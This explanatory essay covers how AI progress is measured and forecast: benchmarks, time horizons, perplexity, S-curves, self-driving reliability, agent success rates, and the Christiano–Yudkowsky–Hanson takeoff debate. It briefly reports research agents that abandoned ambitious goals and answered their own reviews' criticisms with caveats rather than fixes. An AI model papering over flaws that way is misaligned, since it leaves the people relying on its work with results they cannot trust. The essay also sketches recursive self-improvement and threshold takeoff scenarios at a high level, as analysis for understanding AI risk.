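A final score that doubles every 14.6 months grows by almost 5% a month. When the score is 0.2, it rises by about 0.01 a month, and the compute multiplier doubles roughly every ten months. When the score reaches 1.0, it rises by about 0.05 a month, and the multiplier doubles every two months. Steady percentage growth in final scores would therefore look like a large acceleration in efficiency.

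The example's numbers are invented and would produce a gradual acceleration rather than the sharp break that Jaffe and Sherburn found. Their newer trend covers less than a year, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. They warn that other tasks, experts or computing budgets could change the result.

Both measures are valid. Efficiency matters more to a company that has many experiments to run and too few chips, while the final score shows whether the AI found a better solution. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was more efficient than the experts, with a multiplier of 2.3, though the lower bound of the confidence interval is 1.15.

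### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers also disagree about what happens as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing but larger models suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

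Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has 30 steps, each with the same chance of an error, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong. The table shows how the chance of a correct answer changes as the error rate per step repeatedly halves.

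| Chance of error at each step | Completely correct 30-step answers | Number of steps with a 50% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 10% | 4% | 7 |
| 5% | 21% | 14 |
| 2.5% | 47% | 27 |
| 1.25% | 69% | 55 |

Each row represents the same proportional improvement. On a pass/fail test, the ability seems to be missing at first and then to appear within a few rows. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, much of the apparent suddenness disappeared.

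The last column is similar to a time horizon, and it doubles each time the error rate halves. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, cite related earlier work, according to which the length of task that a model can complete may still grow exponentially even if its accuracy on a single step improves by less and less.

Pass/fail scores are still meaningful under this explanation. Someone who needs a working program or a valid proof gets little from one that is 95% correct, so the sudden rise in the middle column may be the change that users notice. But the explanation does mean that a forecaster who had tracked the error at each step could have anticipated the rise.

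Some skills do seem to develop abruptly inside a model. One example is the induction head, a small mechanism that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same thing will follow it again. Induction heads typically form during a short period of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, uses them as a case study of such transitions.

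Overall progress can be smooth even when a model learns separate skills abruptly. If a model learns a thousand small skills at different times, and each one slightly improves its predictions, its average error falls along a nearly smooth curve. Learning can also happen before test results improve. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that first memorized examples of an arithmetic task and much later began to answer new ones correctly. They examined the network's internal calculations and found that a general method had been forming gradually before the test results improved.

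Abrupt learning during training also differs from a jump in the historical record. A model can learn a skill within a few hours of training and still end up only slightly better than the previous model.

### OpenAI's record of prediction error

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures are unusually direct evidence of how OpenAI's models had improved. A base model has been through only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text and code. Later stages turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

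The metric is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower values are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of company code excluded from training.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A recent model scored about 0.76, and Pachocki says it began to solve open problems in mathematics that earlier models could not. Across the three models, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

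Progress between those points was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge. A footnote in OpenAI's post describes a steep acceleration in 2026 and attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

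Whether this counts as a jump depends on where the earlier trend begins. The score barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and at that rate the gains of 2026 would have taken many years. But between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score fell by 0.08 in about a year. At that rate, the further fall of 0.15 to the recent model would have taken about two years, and OpenAI's base models took about three.

The curve also contradicts the ECI on when progress sped up. The ECI rose faster from 2024, when OpenAI's base models were hardly improving. The metrics can differ because chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* lists among Pachocki's caveats. The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 therefore seems to have come mostly from the later stages of training, while better base models contributed much more in 2026.

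Some of the curve's shape could be measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the figures for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that the shape was an artifact. Mowshowitz doubted that, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. Nobody can predict every token of new code, so there must also be a lowest possible score, and progress on the metric will slow as models approach it.

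### Does AI follow a series of S-curves?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged the idea that AI capabilities were growing exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. An S-curve looks almost exactly exponential at first, but its growth slows after a midpoint and eventually stops. They put the midpoint at June 6, 2025, which would mean the slowdown had already begun.

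They also proposed a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here *base* and *reasoning* are S-curves that depend on a model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Models without reasoning get only the base part. Because the two parts multiply, the total can continue to look exponential if reasoning starts to improve quickly just as base models level off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps rising rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint, then levels off.

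A smooth exponential trend can consist of several technologies that each reach a limit, as in computing hardware. The trend continues only if a new technology arrives in time.

In the fitted model, base capabilities passed their midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning capabilities would pass theirs in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

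The single S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential trend (27 against 340), but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, so it had to match the few longest ones closely. METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats a 10% error as equally serious for short and long horizons. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested their models on the same data they used to fit them. They describe a plateau as a plausible alternative, rather than a firm forecast.

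Results from later models quickly contradicted the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of about 3 hours, so the ceiling should be no higher than about 6 hours. (METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated 14 models in January. In the older data that Ge and colleagues used, GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours, which implies an even lower ceiling.) GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12, although the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is below the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the longest horizon its tasks could measure reliably.

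The two-part model is harder to reject. It predicts nearly the same horizons as METR until July 2026, so results from Claude Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos model can't distinguish between the two forecasts. METR's November update found continued exponential growth in some capabilities, which counts against a plateau. But the forecasts had separated only about four months earlier, and an S-curve still rises quickly just after its midpoint.

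OpenAI's perplexity figures, a separate check on the first part of the model, support the claim that base models had nearly stopped improving by 2024, at least at OpenAI. They also show rapid improvement in 2026, which the model did not predict. Ge and colleagues had expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough came. That condition makes the forecast hard to use, because the curves don't show when the next breakthrough will come.

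## How quickly does an AI system go from first success to reliable use?

Korzekwa's claims are about individual inventions, so they fit a single AI ability better than an index that averages many abilities. A single ability also has something like a first demonstration, when a model first succeeds a few times on a test that earlier models failed almost completely.

In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can carry out everyday tasks on an ordinary computer. The last figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how often the company's agents complete real requests from its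 researchers without help. (An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line.)

| Ability | Early score | Later score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Same standard harness |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 50 problems at first, then a corrected set of 43 |
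| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 12.2%, April 2024 | 75.0%, March 2026 | Corrected tasks for the later score, which OpenAI reported for its own model |
| Research requests of 2–4 hours at OpenAI | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | Real work, so the mix of tasks may have changed |

These scores rose about as fast as Korzekwa would expect, but they depend on test conditions such as the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to use for comparisons.

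The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released corrections for errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some early failures may have been correct answers. The improvement is still far too large for the corrections to explain. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026), Astra later solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

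On OSWorld, the later score is slightly above the 72.4% that computer science students achieved. But an agent that fails a quarter of its tasks still needs supervision. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reports a similar failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, about a third, though the "production attempts" in its title were structured benchmark tests.

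Benchmark results are biased toward showing rapid early progress, because designers choose tasks that current models fail and people then pay most attention to the tests on which scores start to rise. Scores can stay low for years before that happens. On the first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, OpenAI's general-purpose models went from 0% in 2020 to only about 5% in early 2024, before an experimental version of o3 scored 88% that December.

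AI systems can also score well on benchmarks long before they are useful in practice. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

### Why steady progress looks like a surge

A benchmark score rises fastest in the middle of its range. Near 0%, a better model still fails most questions, and near 100%, few questions remain to be gained. If a model's score *s* follows the S-curve that Ho and colleagues used, and its underlying capability grows at a steady rate *g*, then:

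rate of change of the score = α·g·s·(1 − s)

The parameter α again sets how quickly scores respond to capability. The product s·(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but about 0.02 at 2% or 98%, so the same progress raises the score about 13 times as fast at 50%.

Converting scores to log odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), removes this effect. On this scale, steady capability growth produces a straight line. The ARC Prize Foundation's results for ARC-AGI-3 come close to one:

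| Date | Best model | Score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The score's rise appears to accelerate sharply when measured in percentage points, but not in log odds. The score rose by about 7 percentage points a month until July and 24 a month after that, while its log odds rose by about 1.1 a month and then 1.0.

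Three results are too few to establish a trend, and ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a model completes levels as well as whether it finishes them. The benchmark squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores only 1% for that level. A model that takes three times as many scores 11%, and one that matches the baseline scores 100%. Models could therefore have improved considerably before their scores rose much.

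When a system's success rate is already high, a small change in it can matter a great deal to users. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures.

### Self-driving cars

Cars could drive themselves most of the time decades before anyone could safely remove the driver. In 1987 a van from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at about 60 miles an hour. In 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. Without a person at the wheel, it could have crashed on any of the remaining 51 or so miles.

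DARPA, the US military's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, the best entry covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert course before getting stuck. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. The best distance had risen about 18-fold in 19 months, which is consistent with Korzekwa's claim. But the course had no ordinary traffic or pedestrians. In 2007, six vehicles finished a third race, driving among other cars on the streets of a closed air base.

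Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired several people from the winning teams. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That was 33 years after Dickmanns's autobahn drive and 15 years after Stanley's win.

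Progress during those years seems to have been rapid by at least one measure, the distance the cars drove between takeovers by a test driver. Google reported 341 cases in which a driver had to take over during 424,331 miles in California up to November 2015, or one about every 1,240 miles. For 2020, its successor, Waymo, reported one every 29,945 miles, which means the distance had doubled roughly every 14 months. These are the company's own counts and depend partly on where the cars drove.

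The cars still had far to go. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. Going from 1,240 miles between takeovers to 500,000 takes almost nine doublings, or about ten years at that pace. This overstates the gap, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, but it shows how a technology can improve exponentially for a decade and still not be ready.

Rare failures are also slow to measure. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than *r*, a company has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

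m = ln(20) ÷ r

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that they matched this rate or did better, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance, and a major change to the software during that time could make the earlier miles less relevant.

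Faults also become harder to find as they become rarer. In a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day, a fault that occurs every 1,000 miles will appear about ten times a day, while one that occurs every million miles will appear once every 100 days on average. Engineers can find faults faster with simulations and larger fleets, but simulations are of limited help with events that nobody has thought to include.

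A company can also lose permission to operate after a single failure. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests for months and sold its self-driving division in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

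Waymo expanded, and by early 2026 it was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, who worked with or for Waymo, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. This is good evidence about injuries, but the study covered too few miles to draw strong conclusions about deaths. Rare situations still cause trouble. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

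### Why long jobs need very reliable steps

A self-driving car makes thousands of decisions on every trip, and an office task also has steps that can go wrong. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step and can't correct its mistakes has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing a 20-step job. It would need 98.9% reliability at each step to finish 80% of the time, and 99.95% to finish 99% of the time.

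Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes can do much better. An agent that makes an error at 5% of steps but repairs half of them in time effectively succeeds at 97.5% of steps and finishes 60% of 20-step jobs. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes about 90%. Some of the recent improvement in long tasks could come from better checking, even if models still make nearly as many mistakes.

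Time horizons depend heavily on the success rate required. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) mainly reports horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The model's actual 80% horizon is less than a third of that, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI. A model can fail some short tasks almost every time and finish some long ones easily.

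In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects that the 50% standard does not address reliability at all and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Extending the curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons would put its 95% horizon at about two minutes. A handful of badly designed tasks could distort that extrapolation, but Marcus is right that a long 50% horizon gives little assurance about work that nobody will check.

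### When coding agents became dependable

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was introduced in February 2025 and took nine months to become dependable for Simon Willison, an experienced programmer who writes about AI tools. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he recalls that he did not use it for his daily work at first because he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster. That changed in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model he had used with it that generally got things right. OpenAI's Codex became reliably useful to him at about the same time.

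METR's measurements did not show the same change in reliability. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5 set a record for its 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Willison may have used different kinds of tasks from METR's. Small gains in reliability can also make an agent much more useful.

Suppose a task takes a programmer *T* minutes by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes *r* minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the programmer does the work by hand after a failure, the average time is:

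time with the agent = r + (1 − p)·T

If a task takes a person an hour, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 30 minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time saves no time on average. Raising the success rate from 60% to 90%, an increase of half, quadruples the average time saved from six minutes to 24. A user could easily describe this as a sudden change even if each model was only a little better than the last.

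Willison describes two more such changes. From June 2026, models of the Claude Fable class could often reach a goal by persistence if he gave them suitable tools. In the autumn, models became good at designing games. A game that Claude Fable 5 built for him in August looked right but played badly, and in September he was still telling audiences that making a game fun was a human skill. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had made a dull strategy game entertaining after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing. These are one enthusiastic user's experiences, and he chose the turning points with hindsight.

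### Where unreliable systems are already useful

Coding agents had an advantage over self-driving cars because a programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. Even a system with a low success rate can be useful when its failures do little harm and its successes are easy to recognize. If an agent solves a problem half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time. Repeated attempts help much less if the agent fails for the same reason every time.

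Mathematics is an extreme case of a field where an unreliable AI system can still be useful. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that only 6.5% of the 200 answers the researchers could clearly evaluate were useful. That success rate would be unacceptable in a self-driving car, but a few solutions to open problems can be worth hundreds of failures.

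Checking a result can take longer than finding it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes OpenAI's September announcement that about ten thousand agents had found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The agents worked for 88 hours, and it took another 17 to formalize the proof and check it in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when the paper was written later that month. The reviewers also had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim, which Lean cannot check.

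Research without a clear test of success is harder for agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a 2026 test in which researchers from Princeton University and elsewhere gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day, and when their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

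### Naam's comparison with real work

The largest challenge to benchmark-based estimates comes from Ramez Naam, who compared them in November 2026 with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style time horizons. He found that, at 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as the one he derived from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

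He also estimated that the best model available on September 1 had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer comparisons because they use the same models in both settings.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below assumes that the success rate falls along an S-curve as the logarithm of task length increases. It assigns the two groups of tasks lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

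| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and supports his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. So the same data show almost no growth or rapid growth, depending on the success rate chosen.

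The 80% estimate is also fragile, because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would rise to 36 minutes. Worse results on long tasks would thus imply better performance on short ones, so results from two groups of tasks are weak evidence about a third.

The two kinds of horizon also don't measure quite the same thing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take a capable person new to the project two hours. An experienced OpenAI researcher might do it in far less time, so OpenAI could record the same task as shorter. METR also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

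OpenAI's numbers also involve judgment. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series from September, explains that an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded and that the analysis left out uncertain cases. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's November report cautions that researchers may also give models harder work as the models improve. This would hide some of the progress.

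Naam responds to three objections: that Epoch's index may not be the best measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and that some of the requests may be impossible. Impossible requests could matter a lot at a high success rate. If nobody could have completed 15% of the requests, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

The objection about Anthropic is harder to settle because the company has published less detailed data. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, but this does not directly contradict Naam's comparison, since models can improve faster and still be unreliable on ordinary requests.

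Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is closer to Naam's view. It concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end. That finding is about the pace of research, so it does not confirm Naam's estimate of nine minutes.

AI systems plausibly perform much better on benchmarks than at real work, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between the two that METR acknowledges: a computer can score the benchmark tasks automatically, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involve working with other agents. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected, and that people may disagree about whether they were done well.

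Success rates also vary with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, and notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

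Yet OpenAI's researchers valued these agents highly. When the company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. People can overstate such preferences when they don't have to act on them, but the answers suggest that agents can be very useful long before they reach 80% success on tasks of several hours.

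### The falling price of a given ability

An AI ability can also become more useful by getting cheaper. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a 286-fold fall, or a halving about every three months.

The rate depends on the ability. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. The fastest declines were recent, so they may not last. A cheaper model that matches an older one on a test may be worse at tasks the test doesn't cover.

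The first ARC-AGI test shows an even steeper fall, in cost per task instead of cost per token:

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (experimental version) | 88% | about $4,500 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The cost fell more than 8,000-fold in about 14 months while the score rose. The first result was unusually expensive because o3 made many attempts at each puzzle, so part of the saving came from needing fewer attempts. This resembles the pattern Korzekwa described, in which people sacrifice everything else, in this case low cost, to reach a milestone first.

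Cheaper models do not necessarily reduce spending, because people use them more and switch to better ones. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 in October.

Agents can also be cheaper than people on small jobs but not on larger ones. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors' work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest had already produced a 33-fold speedup over 82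 improvements, so few easy gains remained for people or agents.

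## What does this history imply about how fast AI could advance?

People who apply this history to AI usually reason that a crude version of a technology comes first and attracts money and people once it shows promise. Growth then speeds up because more effort goes into the technology while many easy faults remain to be fixed, as happened with lasers in the 1960s and optical fiber in the 1980s. If AI follows the same course, AI systems will do research badly before they do it well, companies will invest more as the systems become useful, and progress will speed up before any system can replace every human researcher.

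"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is continuous if capability stays close to a trend that people could have extrapolated, and discontinuous if it leaps ahead of that trend. The argument from history favors a continuous takeoff, which can still be very fast if the trend is steep.

### Fast progress without a jump

If a company released a new model every month and its pace of progress suddenly rose tenfold, each model would contain ten months of progress at the old rate. Because each would arrive one month after the last, each release would add only nine months to the company's lead over the old trend. AI Impacts does not count a step that small as even a moderate jump. After a year, however, the company would be nine years ahead of the old trend. For a single monthly release to be a ten-year jump, the pace would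 have to rise 121-fold.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a definition that allows for this. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If successive doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, the takeoff would be slow by this definition, yet the economy would grow eightfold in the last seven years. Many writers now say "continuous" instead because "slow" was misleading.

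### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Christiano expects progress to be smooth on metrics that many people are working hard to improve. Most technologies combine many smaller inventions and usually still work, though less well, if a few are missing. A team that could build a good version in a year could therefore build a slightly worse one sooner. Competitors also make each improvement as it becomes available, so they rarely leave a large gain for one team to make all at once.

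On this view, the first AI that can do all of a researcher's work quickly and cheaply will follow systems that do most of it, or do all of it slowly and at great expense. Those weaker systems will already have sped up research and changed the economy.

Christiano guessed that, for the kinds of algorithms people care about, roughly 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement. AI Impacts' figure is similar, with large robust jumps accounting for about 14% of progress in its average trend, although the group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Christiano also accepts that jumps can happen when a technology is necessarily much better than its predecessors as soon as it works, for example because it needs a huge investment that no one can make in stages. The atomic bomb resembles this case because it needs a critical mass.

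### Yudkowsky's threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 that AI could advance much more abruptly. An AI that improves its own design might find a few improvements and then run out. A slightly better one might improve itself enough to find still more improvements, and keep going.

He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones, and grows if it leads to 1.0006. After about 1,155 generations, the first reaction has halved and the second has doubled, although the two differ by only about a tenth of a percent per generation. A researcher who tracked only the quality of the design would see almost no change when the reaction went from dying out to growing.

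The comparison with Fermi's reactor supports a sudden change in the rate of AI progress better than a sudden jump in capability. The reactor's output rose smoothly, doubling about every two minutes, and Fermi's team could shut it down. If AI crossed a similar threshold, its progress might still look continuous, but people might have little time to respond.

Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees and are only about three times as large, but humans developed science and went to the Moon. This suggests that a modest change in design can greatly increase what a mind can do. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so it could leave large gains unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to improve the abilities that matter, so they should make these gains sooner.

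### Cars and horses

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated AI takeoff again in November 2021. In the discussion that followed, a commenter defending Yudkowsky's side argued that there are several ways to do most things, and some improve much faster than others. When people switch from a slow-improving method to a fast-improving one, as they did from horses to cars, the rate of progress changes abruptly. On this view, if someone discovers a faster way to improve general intelligence, it could make existing AI methods obsolete.

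Christiano agreed that faster methods replace slower ones, but said this happens all the time without a jump. The new method usually starts out worse, improves until it is about equal to the old one, and then overtakes it. After that, progress is faster, at least for a while. He thought, for example, that there had been many bad cars well before there were good ones, though he admitted he did not know the history in detail.

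The commenter answered that a bad start makes an abrupt change more likely. Few people invest in a method while it is worse than the existing one, which leaves room for rapid improvement once they switch. The poor quality of early cars also did little to help people whose living depended on horses, because cars hardly affected the demand for horses until they were good enough to replace them. The commenter added that a few new technologies have enormous effects, so even if such upsets are rare, a forecaster who relies on the usual rate will miss the ones that matter most.

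The history of the car supports part of each argument. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900, 458,000 in 1910 and 8.1 million in 1920. Between 1900 and 1910 registrations doubled about every 21 months, so anyone who followed them had years of warning. But the number of horses and mules on American farms did not peak until the late 1910s, at close to 27 million. A horse breeder who looked only at that number would have seen no decline until millions of cars were already on the road.

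Christiano's point therefore holds for people who track the new technology, while the commenter's holds for people who track only the old one. AI researchers track many methods, and with so much money in the field, a much better one is less likely to go unnoticed. Most AI researchers overlooked neural networks before AlexNet, but even AlexNet was only about three years ahead of the earlier trend.

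### Hanson's many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argued that most innovation comes from many small improvements, and that a capable AI system would need many tools and much specific knowledge, not just one deep insight into how minds work. A small team that found such an insight would still lack most of the other pieces, and it could get them more easily by trading with others than by inventing them all itself. Hanson therefore doubted that one project could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else.

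He later cited evidence that citations are distributed similarly across academic fields. In every field, a few papers attract far more citations than the rest, but no field seems to depend on a few great papers much more than other fields do. He saw no reason to expect AI to be an exception. But citations are a loose measure of progress, because a paper can attract thousands of them without making AI systems more capable.

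Hanson's view also allows for fast growth. He estimated that the world economy's growth sped up about 250-fold when people took up farming and about 60-fold with the rise of industry. If a third change of similar size happened today, the world economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, would double every three weeks to three months. Many organizations and small inventions could produce that growth without any single project taking over.

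### Which history favors whom?

| | Expected path | History that fits | History that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Weaker versions first, then smooth and possibly very fast progress | Ocean liners, jet cars, computing hardware | Atomic bomb, first nonstop Atlantic flight |
| Yudkowsky | Modest effects below a threshold, then a very rapid advance | Atomic bomb, first ICBM | Cars, and AI itself since 2012 |
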